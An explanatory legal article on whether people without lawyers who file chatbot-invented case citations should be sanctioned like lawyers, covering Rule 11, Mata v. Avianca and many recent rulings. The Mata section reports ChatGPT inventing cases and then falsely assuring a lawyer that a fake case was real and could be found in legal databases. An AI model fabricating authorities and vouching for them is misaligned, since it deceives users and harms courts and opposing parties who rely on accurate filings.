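# AI legal help for people without lawyers, and whether they should be penalised like lawyers for its errors

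## People without lawyers, legal chatbots and the rules on what they file

An unrepresented litigant is a person who takes part in a court case without a lawyer. American courts use the Latin label "pro se", meaning "for oneself". These litigants have long had to learn the law from books, court clerks, friends and, more recently, search engines. Since late 2022 they have also had chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in ordinary language and draft legal documents on request. The drafts are often good enough to file, but some cite court decisions that do not exist. Judges in the United States and elsewhere now penalise people who file such citations. Lawyers, judges and scholars disagree about whether someone with no legal training should face the same penalties as a lawyer, and about how much of the blame belongs to the company that made the chatbot.

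### Why so many people have no lawyer

An American who faces a criminal charge and cannot afford a lawyer gets one at public expense. There is generally no such right in civil cases, which may involve a home, a debt, a job or the custody of a child.

Legal aid helps some of the people who can't afford a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which Congress set up in 1974, is the largest funder of free civil legal help for people on low incomes. It funds independent nonprofit offices around the country. According to its *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*, those offices turn away 1.8 million eligible applicants a year, 49% of the total, for lack of resources. Of the people they do help, 29% get full representation and the rest get advice or some brief service. This help may soon shrink, because in 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted to cut the corporation's budget from $540 million to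 $268 million, according to the corporation's *House advances funding bill* (2026).

The most quoted figure in this field comes from the Legal Services Corporation's *2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022), based on a survey of more than 5,000 adults in late 2021. Low-income Americans got no legal help, or too little, for 92% of the civil problems that affected them substantially. That figure includes problems for which people never sought help, and they sought it only a quarter of the time. The shortage also extends beyond the poor, since the figure was 78% among people with incomes at least four times the poverty line. Still, cost explains a good deal of it. Of the low-income people who had not sought help for a problem, 46% cited worry about cost as a reason, and 53% of all low-income respondents doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford.

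They are probably right to doubt it. Yonathan Arbel's *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* cites an average lawyer's rate of $292 an hour and a cost of between $2,754 and $6,370 for common disputes. The State Justice Institute's *New Report on the Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* describes a study of 925,344 civil cases from ten urban counties by the National Center for State Courts, a research body that serves the state judiciaries. Three-quarters of the judgments were for $5,200 or less, which would pay for less than eighteen hours of a lawyer's time at $292 an hour. The judgments date from 2012 and 2013 and the hourly rate from 2023, so adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap a little, but in most of these cases hiring a lawyer would have made no financial sense even for someone with savings.

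At least one side had no lawyer in more than three-quarters of the same cases, and it was usually the defendant, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *3/4 of civil cases have one unrepresented party* (2015). No one seems to have replaced that estimate with a better national one. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) gives the same share, 75%, for some 20 million civil cases a year. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How to Make Civil Courts More Open, Effective, and Equitable* (2023) describes the typical dispute as one between a company with a lawyer and an individual without one. Federal courts hear far fewer cases than state courts, but people without lawyers bring about a third of new federal suits and appeals, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, and the share from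 people outside prison is growing.

### What they ask chatbots to do

People have to recognise that they have a legal claim before they can file any paperwork, and many with a good claim do not. Arbel tells the story of Eloisa Veles, a woman in Queens who took a housekeeping job for a promised $600 a week and got $300. She said the family had "stiffed" her, which a lawyer would have called a breach of contract. Sociologists describe the route from injury to lawsuit as "naming, blaming, claiming": a person has to see the harm as a wrong, attach it to someone responsible, and then demand a remedy. Most grievances never get through all three steps. A chatbot can put a plain account like Veles's into terms that a court recognises, so Arbel expects the technology to bring out claims that surveys of legal need never counted, including bad ones.

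The National Center for State Courts' *Is GenAI revolutionizing court filings?* uses an invented example to show how a chatbot can draft a filing. A homeowner pays a contractor $25,000 towards a new bathroom, and the contractor never starts. The sum matters a great deal to the homeowner but is too small to interest a lawyer. In three sentences, the homeowner gives a chatbot the facts and the county (Faulkner County, Arkansas) and asks for a petition. The Center ran that request through GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and got back what it called a "decent petition", with blanks for the names and a suggestion to consult a lawyer. The Center had no data on how many people file this way.

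Once a case is under way, litigants ask chatbots what the other side's motion (a formal request to the judge, for example to dismiss the case) means and how to answer it. Before a hearing, they may ask what the judge is likely to want to know. Some people consult a chatbot because they dislike what their lawyer told them. Daniel Kalish (2026) describes one such case in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it. The lawyer reminded her that she had signed a release that ruled this out. According to the insurer, which is now suing OpenAI, she then took the matter to ChatGPT.

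Answering a motion is where the trouble with invented cases tends to start, because an answer usually has to cite law.

### Citations, and how a chatbot invents one

American judges decide cases largely by following statutes and earlier decisions, so a litigant making a legal argument has to cite them. For example, "Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx Corp., 496 U.S. 384 (1990)" refers to the decision that begins on page 384 of volume 496 of the Supreme Court's reports. The judge and the opponent can then read the decision and check whether it supports the argument. Courts receive too many papers for judges to research every point from scratch, so they rely on the parties to cite real sources and to check each other's.

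A fabricated citation is a reference in a court paper to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. It differs from a misdescribed authority, which is a real case or statute that the filer cites for a point it does not support. A fabricated citation forces the opponent to pay someone to search for something that does not exist.

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, generates text by repeatedly picking a likely continuation, based on patterns in an enormous body of writing. Legal citations follow a rigid format of two names, a volume, an abbreviation, a page, a court and a year, so a model can produce one that looks right whether or not the case exists. Citations to famous cases are usually correct because the training text repeats them so often, but a model may invent a citation when asked a narrow question that no case addresses. It cannot look the case up unless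 its developer has connected it to a search tool, and even then errors can occur. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Alberto Rodriguez, 2026) describes a 2025 California case in which a lawyer filed a citation to a nonexistent case after using an AI product from the legal research company LexisNexis, even though the product draws on a database of real decisions. The rate of such errors varies widely between models and tasks.

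### Mata v. Avianca

In the first well-known instance, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs international air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had about thirty years' experience, nearly all of it in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine", for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. ChatGPT generated some cases, then produced more at his request.

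One of the results was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It came with a docket number, a volume and page, and a panel of three real judges, one of whom sat on a different court. The volume and page are those of an unrelated case. Schwartz later testified that he had looked for the full decision, failed to find it, and cited the case anyway because he did not believe ChatGPT could make one up. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading any of the authorities it cited.

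Avianca's lawyers told the court in March 2023 that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the brief. When the judge ordered them to produce the decisions, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. At some point Schwartz asked the chatbot whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case was real and could be found in the standard legal databases.

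In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on one of the invented opinions, as the ABA Journal reported in *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel wrote that there is nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool, and that if the lawyers had owned up in March or April, "the record now would look quite different". This widely cited case about AI and fake law therefore concerned two professionals who ignored several warnings and misled a judge, which makes it an awkward precedent for a tenant who files a chatbot's fake cases but does neither.

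### What Rule 11 requires

Castel relied mainly on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers most papers that people file in civil cases in federal trial courts.

The rule applies to "an attorney or unrepresented party" alike. Anyone who signs or files a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that it has no improper purpose such as harassment or delay, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An argument does not break the rule merely by being wrong, but Castel reasoned that citing an invented decision does, because a fake opinion is not "existing law".

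The certificate covers only the person's knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so it does not guarantee that the filing is accurate. Much of the argument over laypeople is about whether "the circumstances" include the fact that the filer never went to law school. The duty also continues after filing. Someone who learns that a case is fake breaks the rule by continuing to rely on it, even if the original filing was innocent.

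Rodriguez traces three versions of the rule, which differ in how harsh they are. The 1938 version applied only to people who acted in bad faith, and courts rarely used it. In 1983 the Supreme Court, which issues the federal rules, replaced the bad-faith test with an objective test of reasonable inquiry and made penalties compulsory. Under that version, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), held that the objective test also applied to a client who had signed court papers. Critics complained that the 1983 rule was deterring lawyers from making novel arguments, and in 1993 the Court kept the reasonable inquiry requirement but left penalties to the judge's discretion.

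A penalty can arise in two ways. An opponent who objects to a paper must first send the filer a motion for sanctions, then wait 21 days before filing it with the court. A filer who withdraws or corrects the paper within that period, known as the safe harbor, avoids the motion. Alternatively, judges can act on their own initiative by issuing an order to show cause, which requires the filer to explain why no penalty should follow. There is no safe harbor from such an order. In the lawyers' cases that Rodriguez collected, courts had generally used these orders to deal with AI-invented authorities. If they treat unrepresented people the same way, the safe harbor, which seems the most lenient part of the rule for a beginner, will often be unavailable.

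The federal appeals courts disagree about how much fault judges must find before penalising a filer on their own initiative. Most ask whether the filer behaved reasonably. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct "akin to contempt", a phrase from the 1993 committee notes. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, goes further and requires bad faith, on the ground that the filer has had no chance to withdraw the filing. Because of this standard, Castel closely examined what Schwartz and LoDuca knew. The lawyer in *United States v. Cohen* (2024) was not fined for the same reason. He had cited three invented cases supplied by his client, Michael Cohen, believing that another lawyer had found them, and the judge saw at most "extreme carelessness".

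A sanction under Rule 11 must be no more severe than needed to deter the filer, or others in a similar position, from doing the same. Judges can strike the paper, issue a reprimand, order training, impose a fine payable to the court or refer a lawyer for professional discipline. Under this rule, they can make the filer pay the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent asked for sanctions by motion and the payment is needed for deterrence. Many opponents have to bear the expense themselves because the rule isn't meant to compensate them.

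All of this is federal law, but most people without lawyers are in state court. States have their own rules, and some closely copy the federal ones. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, for instance, binds an unrepresented party in nearly the same words.

### Three standards of fault

Suppose a landlord in such a state sues to evict a tenant, Ana, over unpaid rent. Ana, who has no lawyer, asks a chatbot for decisions in which a landlord's failure to make repairs excused a tenant from paying, and it gives her three. She looks up the first two at the public library and finds that both are real and roughly match the chatbot's descriptions. Her answer to the suit is due that afternoon, so she files it without checking the third case it cites, which does not exist.

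Under strict liability, Ana is responsible, because that standard holds people responsible for a harmful result regardless of how careful they were or what they believed. Her trip to the library might persuade the judge to impose a lighter penalty, but it doesn't affect whether she broke the rule.

Under a negligence standard, Ana is responsible only if she took less care than a reasonable person would have, and it is hard to say whether she did. A reasonable lawyer reads every case before citing it, so a lawyer who did what Ana did would lose. But a reasonable tenant with one afternoon and no training might well think that two out of two was a decent sign. The result depends almost entirely on whether the judge compares Ana with the lawyer or the tenant. Most courts read Rule 11 as a negligence rule.

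Under a bad-faith standard, which covers only knowing or reckless wrongdoing, Ana would not be penalised, because she believed the case was real and had some reason to. She would be penalised if the landlord's lawyer wrote to say that the third case was fictitious and she kept citing it without checking it again, which is roughly what Schwartz did.

In practice, the first two standards can be closer than their definitions suggest. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes for anyone who knows where to look, so a judge may treat an invented case as proof in itself that the filer did not check enough. The standard is still called negligence, but applied this way it leaves very little room for an excuse. Rodriguez quotes a federal judge in California who told a lawyer that responsibility "is not diminished in the least when the machine goes rogue".

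Two other areas of law are relevant to Ana's position. Courts read unrepresented litigants' papers charitably and overlook defects of form, under a rule called liberal construction. Every US state also restricts the unauthorized practice of law, which means giving legal advice or representation without a licence. What the chatbot did for Ana might or might not fit that description.

Suppose the landlord's lawyer spent $1,000 of time looking for the third case. The landlord pays for that time unless someone else does. The court could charge Ana as it would charge a lawyer, or charge her less because of what she earns and what she could have known. Or the company whose product wrote the citation could pay.

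## The case for one standard for every filer

Many American judges would tell Ana that she owed the court the same care as a lawyer. The Arizona Court of Appeals made one of the fullest arguments for this view in *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka* (2026). A trial court had accepted a dead woman's will as valid and put her daughter, Kim Dineen, in charge of the estate. Dineen's brother, Jeffrey Kotchka, appealed without a lawyer.

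Six of the eight citations in Kotchka's opening brief were defective, and two of those six referred to cases that do not exist. The judges called him to a hearing to explain himself under oath. He said he had used AI research tools, had no legal training and had not meant to mislead anyone, and he admitted he had checked nothing. The court struck the false citations and found no other authority in the brief to support his arguments. It therefore treated every issue in the appeal as waived, meaning he had lost the right to have it decided, and left the ruling on the will in place. He must also pay the part of Dineen's legal fees that the false citations caused.

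Judge Brian Furuya, who wrote the opinion, thought AI could help people without lawyers fix their grammar, tighten their drafts and summarise long documents. But he refused to treat good intentions as a defence, because that would mean tolerating indifference to whether court papers are true. The judges took Kotchka's inexperience and lack of intent into account only when choosing the penalty.

In most rulings in this area, everyone has the same duty but the penalty varies, so a judge who holds Ana to a lawyer's standard may still order her to pay less than a lawyer would.

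### Why judges refuse to make an exception

A fabricated citation wastes as much of the opponent's time when a layperson files it as when a lawyer does, and some opponents have little money. In *Sheerer v. Panas* (2026), Anna Sheerer, an unemployed mother, asked the California Court of Appeal to review a child support order that left out her ex-husband's bonuses and company stock. Her ex-husband, Thomas Panas, represented himself and filed a brief that cited at least two nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to real ones. He also asked the judges to have the trial court consider penalising her.

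The judges held Panas to a lawyer's standard, relying on an older California Supreme Court decision, which warned that special treatment for people without lawyers would be "unfair to the other parties to litigation". Panas was also the richer parent. He had declared a salary of $19,640 a month, and by mid-March 2024 he had received more than $121,000 in stock that year. Sheerer did have lawyers for the appeal, from a large firm and a nonprofit, but exempting everyone without a lawyer would still have protected Panas at the expense of the poorer parent.

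Courts also lose time. Judge Lott of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, quoted by the law firm RumbergerKirk in *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, pointed out that a chatbot lets an inexperienced litigant file many plausible arguments at almost no cost. The opponent and the judge then have to work out why arguments that sound right are wrong, which Lott thought took more effort than dealing with a traditional appeal by someone without a lawyer. The harms Rodriguez lists also include damage to the reputation of judges and courts and the loss of a chance to make a credible argument.

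Equal harm is a good reason for making somebody pay, but it does not show that the filer did anything wrong. A landlord's lawyer would spend the same hours searching for Ana's third case even if she had spent a week checking her citations. To blame the filer, judges must also argue that the check is easy.

Deciding whether a case supports a legal argument may take training, but people without lawyers can check whether the case exists, mostly by looking up a name, a volume and a page. Panas told the court that he had not knowingly filed anything false. The judges replied that his ignorance was "a direct result of his failure to verify citations". By February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, had said in a lawyer's case that ignorance of the risks of unchecked AI drafting was certainly no longer an excuse, if it ever had been.

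That last point is weaker for laypeople. Furuya acknowledged that people without lawyers may not know how often chatbots invent cases, and that a polished draft can give them false confidence. He answered that everyone who files a paper has to make sure it is accurate, whatever tool they used. This duty is older than chatbots and does not depend on knowing how they fail. Someone who copied a citation from a neighbour's letter would also have had to look it up.

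Supporters of a single standard also fear that people would exploit an exemption. In The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts*, Frank Emmert, a law professor at Indiana University, describes a cynical litigant who reasons that they may win if nobody notices a fake case, and at worst will get a telling-off if somebody does. Litigants can also take advantage of leniency without being so calculating. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reprints part of an order about a plaintiff whose earlier brief contained at least 17 fake cases, quotations and statements of law or fact. The judge let those errors pass, and a later motion contained 13 more.

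An exemption might also cover work that the litigant did not do. *Citing the Unseen* (2026), a comparison of rulings from several countries, mentions a litigant without a lawyer who hired an unlicensed online consultant to write an appeal brief. The consultant apparently used AI, and the brief cited fictitious cases. The court dismissed the appeal as frivolous and ordered the litigant to pay damages towards the opponent's costs. If judges excused every unrepresented filer, consultants like this one could sell unchecked briefs, and neither they nor their customers would answer to the court for the errors.

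These are anecdotes, and they don't show that leniency causes repetition. Some people ignore both warnings and threats. In May 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the permanent dismissal of a credit-reporting suit after the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, repeatedly ignored warnings about AI errors and breaches of local rules, according to *11th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Case For Repeated Errors, Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026). The argument about incentives needs evidence that penalties change what people file. The arguments from fairness to opponents and the ease of checking would still hold even if penalties deterred nobody.

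### One duty, many penalties

In *Williams v. Kirch* (2025), a small-claims appeal, Judge Nancy Vaidik of the Indiana Court of Appeals noted that Kurt Williams had cited several nonexistent cases, and cautioned lawyers and unrepresented litigants alike to verify what they cite.

Five months later the same court decided *Wilcox v. Gingrich*. Steve and Melissa Wilcox had appealed without a lawyer after a jury trial in a dispute with a contractor. The Indiana Lawyer reports that the judges found 14 fabricated cases, along with real cases that the couple had mischaracterised. The judges imposed no fine but warned that they might impose one in future. They also held that the brief broke the appeal rules so badly that the couple had waived every issue, and the judgment against them stood.

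Panas was treated more leniently. The judges disregarded his whole brief and said that a warning another California appeal court had given to lawyers in 2025 also applied to people without lawyers. They could have fined him but didn't, because he had admitted the error and a fine would not have been in the children's interest. He also lost the appeal, but for a different reason. The judges reviewed the support order without relying on his brief and found that the trial court should have counted his bonuses and stock.

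Throwing out a brief can have very different effects, depending on which side filed it. The person who appeals has to show that the trial court made a mistake, so if judges throw out that person's argument, the case usually ends without anyone deciding whether the appellant was right. If they throw out the other side's brief, they can still consider the appeal on its merits. Kotchka and the Wilcoxes were appellants, and Panas was not. Having an argument thrown out may harm an appellant far more than any fine in these cases.

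In August 2026, a different division of the California Court of Appeal, in the Fourth District, did impose a financial penalty. The ruling, *Varma v. The Bank of New York Mellon*, is unpublished, so it generally does not bind later courts. The appellants, a husband and wife without a lawyer, had relied on nonexistent authorities and fabricated quotations. They must pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026). The trial court will set the amount. The couple had admitted the problem and apologised at a hearing, but California Attorney's Fees' *Appeal Sanctions* notes that they also contradicted themselves, which damaged their credibility. Panas had also admitted his error, so an admission probably helps only when the court believes the rest of what the filer says.

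A federal case from Oklahoma shows more clearly how judges decide separately whether a filer broke the rules and what the penalty should be. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach, is suing the Cherokee County School District. He says it removed him from both jobs because he complained about discrimination against female athletes. He accused the district's lawyers of knowingly making false claims and asked the judge to penalise them. His motion relied on eight cases that were either fictitious or wrongly described.

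Michael Berman's *Well-Reasoned "Hallucination" Analysis* quotes the resulting order at length. The judge first asked whether Brownfield had acted as a reasonable person would when he signed the motion. Because Brownfield admitted that he had not checked the citations, the judge found that he had made no reasonable inquiry and had broken Rule 11. The judge considered the penalty only after that finding, and took into account that Brownfield had owned up, promised not to use generative AI again in the case, and completed a two-month course on AI that cost him $1,800. The judge ordered him to pay $500, roughly the price of two hours of a defence lawyer's time.

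The district had asked for $7,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Brownfield still objected to the $500 penalty and asked a more senior judge to cancel it, arguing that precedent entitled people without lawyers to more leniency. The request failed in April 2026. The first judge had promised to construe his papers liberally, but doing so could not make an invented case real.

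Some courts outside the United States have also penalised laypeople. In *Specter Aviation v. Laprade* (2025), a judge of the Superior Court of Quebec ordered Jean Laprade, who was representing himself, to pay C$5,000 for filing citations that AI had made up. The judge accepted that Laprade had been trying to defend himself as well as he could, but still held him responsible for the fabrications. Castel had imposed a penalty of US$5,000 in *Mata*, but he had found that the lawyers there acted in bad faith. According to *Citing the Unseen*, a family court in Singapore was more lenient, ordering an unrepresented litigant to pay about S$1,000 in costs and to declare in writing any use of generative AI in later filings.

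### People without Westlaw

Lawyers usually check citations in Westlaw or LexisNexis, subscription databases that most laypeople cannot search from home. Judges have considered this objection to the claim that checking citations is easy.

In *Wilcox*, the Indiana judges agreed that people without lawyers face "distinct challenges" and usually lack these databases. But Judge Melissa May wrote that "these practical realities" do not excuse a brief built on nonexistent law. The Indiana Tax Court later cited the opinion in a ruling published by FindLaw. The court welcomed responsible use of AI by people without lawyers but insisted that they verify what they cite.

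The Arizona judges suggested that litigants go to a public law library or pay a professional to check their citations. They also faulted Kotchka for not reading the free guides on the court's website, but the court describes these as advising people to read and follow the rules, not as a way to look up cases. In practice, then, most people who cannot pay for help will depend on the library. At least in Florida, they cannot rely on a second chatbot, because an appeal court there has ruled that having AI check citations does not meet the duty to check them, RumbergerKirk reports.

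This is a fair answer to Kotchka, who tried none of these things. It works less well for someone who lives hours from a law library or, like Ana, has one afternoon left. Leaving the citations out is not always safe either. Arizona's appeal rules require an argument to cite legal authority, and judges may treat an argument without it as waived. An appellant who cannot check a case must therefore either cite it unchecked or leave it out and risk having the judges disregard the argument.

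The judges would presumably reply that a fake case does not help even a person with poor access to legal databases. It cannot win the argument honestly, and it costs the opponent money. That seems right, so poor access is a stronger reason for reducing a penalty than for finding that no breach occurred.

### How close this comes to strict liability

Magistrate Judge Jason Robertson, who sits in the federal district that heard Brownfield's case, has published guidelines that sound like strict liability. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026) has a section headed "Responsibility for Accuracy Is Absolute". Litigants may use any lawful tool and need not disclose it, but disclosure will not reduce a penalty. Under the guidelines, a filer's first false citation is as much a breach as the tenth, although whether it is the first or tenth does affect the penalty.

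Yet under the same guidelines, the duty is one of reasonable inquiry under the circumstances, and citing a nonexistent authority only "may" be a violation. Robertson reconciles the two by deciding in advance what a reasonable inquiry includes. A human must verify the cited authority, and a machine's output alone is never enough. Ana would fail this test because of her third case. She might still point to the section on people without lawyers, where Robertson promises to apply the standards the law sets for them but does not explain what those are.

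The main U.S. Supreme Court authority on this point is *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991). Business Guides published trade directories and planted false entries, known as seeds, to catch copiers. In 1986 it asked a federal court for an emergency order against Chromatic, a one-man company run from a garage, and swore that ten of its seeds had appeared in Chromatic's directory. The judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten entries were accurate, so their appearance in Chromatic's directory was not evidence of copying.

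Business Guides eventually showed that it had made a mistake in compiling its list of seeds. The trial judge dismissed its suit anyway and ordered it to pay Chromatic's legal and other expenses, which came to $13,865.66. The Supreme Court upheld the decision by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor applied the objective test even though the mistake was honest, and quoted the trial judge's remark that an hour of checking would have avoided the dispute.

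In dissent, Justice Anthony Kennedy objected to punishing ordinary citizens for honest mistakes, but he was defending people who had hired a lawyer and then signed a paper themselves. He accepted, as the majority did, that the rule governed "those who act as their own attorneys". The 1993 changes to the rule kept the requirement of reasonable inquiry.

A reasonable inquiry into a case must include looking it up, and a search of a reliable source will not find a case that doesn't exist. A person who cites a nonexistent case either did not look it up or, like Schwartz in *Mata*, failed to find it and cited it anyway. Both are breaches, so the judge can infer a breach from the fake citation without hearing how the filer prepared the brief. Furuya reasoned similarly when he wrote that reasonable diligence "will reveal their falsity".

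*$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reports a case before Chief Judge Hala Jarbou of the federal court in western Michigan. Paul Kimmel, a defendant without a lawyer, was warned in August 2025 and then cited dozens more misrepresented or fake cases. He denied using AI and blamed summaries he had found elsewhere. Jarbou did not believe him, but said she did not need to decide where the fakes came from, because their frequency showed that he had not made a reasonable inquiry. She sanctioned him $100 for each of 29 false citations and said she would double the rate next time.

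Jarbou also quoted O'Connor's remark that the legal inquiry expected of a party "may vary from case to case". This is probably the most helpful sentence in *Business Guides* for a layperson, but it did not help Kimmel. It can excuse someone for misjudging a difficult legal question, since a tenant cannot research the law as a lawyer does. It is much less useful to someone who has cited a decision that does not exist.

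Still, the rule isn't quite strict liability, because an explanation can matter. Jarbou considered Kimmel's story and rejected it partly because Kimmel could not identify the sources he had supposedly copied. If he had produced a court's own printed guide containing the wrong citation, he would still have broken a strict liability rule, but he would have had a serious defence under a test of reasonable inquiry, at least if the mistake was isolated.

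Kotchka, Panas and Brownfield all admitted that they had not verified their citations, so their judges never had to rule on someone who made a real effort to check but missed an error. The courts' statements about accuracy were broader than their cases required. A judge could follow all three decisions and still find that Ana's visit to the library was enough, though Robertson's guidelines support the opposite finding.

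Misdescribing a real case can be easier to excuse than citing an invented one. Looking up a real case confirms that it exists, but the filer still has to understand it. Competent lawyers disagree about what decisions mean, so a wrong reading does not prove that nobody read the case. Jarbou said she would not penalise formatting mistakes or occasional accidental misquotations. But some of the real cases in Panas's brief had nothing to do with the subject he cited them for, which even a quick reading should have revealed.

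Judges do not always distinguish invented cases from errors about real ones. Four of Kotchka's six defective citations were to real cases, and the Arizona court charged him for the consequences of all six. Robertson's guidelines list materially inaccurate descriptions of authority alongside invented cases. A litigant who misreads one decision in an otherwise sound brief has a good chance of being believed, but the same mistake will look careless beside two fabrications.

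Penalties can also depend on where a case is heard. Brownfield's judge raised the question of sanctions without a motion from the other side, as Jarbou did with Kimmel, and both applied a test of reasonableness. In the Second Circuit, a judge acting without a motion would have had to find bad faith, so Brownfield, who was careless but candid, might well have paid nothing there. Rodriguez, in an article about lawyers, wants to remove this difference by dropping the bad-faith requirement when judges act on their own initiative. According to the same article, another scholar, Jessica Gunder, expected courts to penalise AI fabrications only when the filer knew that a statement was false or was deliberately indifferent to obvious facts, but Brownfield's judge required neither.

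Arizona's position is harder to classify. The statute under which Kotchka must pay fees requires both a groundless claim and a lack of good faith, so as written it is more forgiving than Rule 11. The judges decided that his indifference showed a lack of good faith. He had checked nothing, and he kept pressing the appeal after his sister's lawyers exposed the fake cases and again after the hearing. The judges also relied on an appeal rule and the court's inherent powers. Ana, who checked what she could, would have a better argument under the statute, provided she withdrew the third case as soon as the landlord objected.

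Florida has gone further than any of these rulings. Since June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a court document there represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to RumbergerKirk. Possible penalties include a reprimand, legal fees and dismissal of the case. If judges read that wording literally, they will not need to infer carelessness from a fake case, because the signer's statement will be untrue. The same would apply to a real case cited inaccurately, where the older test allows more leeway.

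## The case for lighter penalties for people without lawyers

There is a respectable case for doing very little to Ana, even if the judge is certain that she broke the rule. Its supporters argue that blame depends on what someone could have known and was able to do. Ana had one afternoon and a chatbot to do work that lawyers are licensed and paid to do, after years of training in how to find and read cases.

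*New Panic Over Old Mistakes*, an April 2026 column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, argues that generative AI produces old kinds of errors faster but has not created a new kind. Lawyers have always copied from collections of model documents without updating them, and some cases become the standard reference for a point the court never made. The columnist thinks it unfair to penalise people without lawyers for using a tool that finally helps them through the courts. Judges are frustrated by the number of bad filings, but individual litigants did not cause that problem. The columnist has less sympathy for lawyers, because professionals should understand their tools.

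The comparison with older errors is only partly right, because invented cases do more harm. When a lawyer copies a wrong page number, the reader can usually still find the real case, but nobody can find an invented one. That extra harm doesn't make Ana any more to blame for believing the chatbot.

Justice Hinkley, a Canadian judge, suggests in CBA National's *AI blindness in the courtroom* why a layperson might not think to check a chatbot's answer. People who researched their cases with a search engine often got the law wrong, but they knew they were piecing together an answer themselves. A chatbot gives them a finished conclusion. Hinkley finds that they come to court certain of it but unable to explain the reasoning. Even when they become less certain, many cannot follow the correction. Hinkley thinks judges owe these people time and repeated explanation in plain language, but admits that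 courts have no time to spare. The essay is about mistaken legal conclusions, not invented cases, and does not discuss penalties.

Not every judge accepts inexperience as an explanation for failing to check citations. *Julien v. Arthur* (2026), a New York appeal ruling, quotes a federal judge in Connecticut on a plaintiff who blamed his unverified citations on his lack of legal training. The judge replied that this excuse undermined "the capabilities of pro se litigants". That is a poor answer to someone who tried to look a case up and didn't know how, though it is fair to someone who never tried.

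Supporters of lighter penalties could also point out that, since 1993, Rule 11 has barred judges from fining a client for a baseless legal argument that the client's lawyer made. The committee that drafts the rules thought the lawyer should pay. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer therefore risks a Rule 11 fine for citing an invented case, while a landlord whose lawyer cites one does not. The landlord could still lose the argument or even the case. Ana, unlike the landlord, signed the legal argument herself, but she did so because she had nobody else to sign it.

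### A lower duty, or a lighter penalty for breaking the same one

Going easier on people without lawyers can mean two things. Under a lower duty, the judge asks how much checking a reasonable person without legal training would have done. If Ana did that much, she broke no rule. Under an equal duty with a lighter penalty, the two-step approach Brownfield's judge took, she broke the rule just as a lawyer would have, and her situation affects only the penalty. The difference matters even if she pays nothing either way, because a finding that she broke the rule can count against her if she breaks it again.

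The best-known authority for treating laypeople leniently is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haines v. Kerner* (1972). An Illinois prisoner sued without a lawyer, saying that having to sleep on the floor in solitary confinement had aggravated a foot injury and a circulatory illness. The trial judge dismissed his complaint before he could present any evidence. The Supreme Court reversed, holding his complaint to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers".

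*Haines* is a main source of liberal construction, but it gives Ana only limited support because the justices did not have to consider penalties or invented law. The prisoner had described his grievance clumsily, and they gave him a chance to prove it.

The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which drafts the federal rules, connected *Haines* to penalties when it toughened Rule 11 in 1983. In its explanatory notes, published with the rule in *Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers*, the committee wrote that "the standard is the same for unrepresented parties". It added that judges had enough discretion to allow for the special circumstances of people without lawyers, and cited *Haines*. When choosing a penalty, judges were to consider what the person knew, and the committee said they could take a lack of legal advice into account.

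This is an equal duty with a lighter penalty, although the 1983 note leaves a little room for a lower duty. The committee told judges to avoid hindsight and said that a reasonable inquiry might depend on how much time the signer had and whether the signer had relied on another lawyer. The time factor would help Ana, who had only an afternoon, but the other would help her less because a chatbot is not a lawyer.

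In 1993 the committee gave a longer list of considerations for choosing a penalty. Judges may ask whether the conduct was deliberate or careless, whether it was part of a pattern, whether it affected the whole filing or one argument, and how much time and money it wasted. They may also ask whether the person "is trained in the law" and how large a payment would deter someone with that person's finances. But the committee insisted on an objective test for legal arguments, to eliminate any "empty-head pure-heart" justification for frivolous ones.

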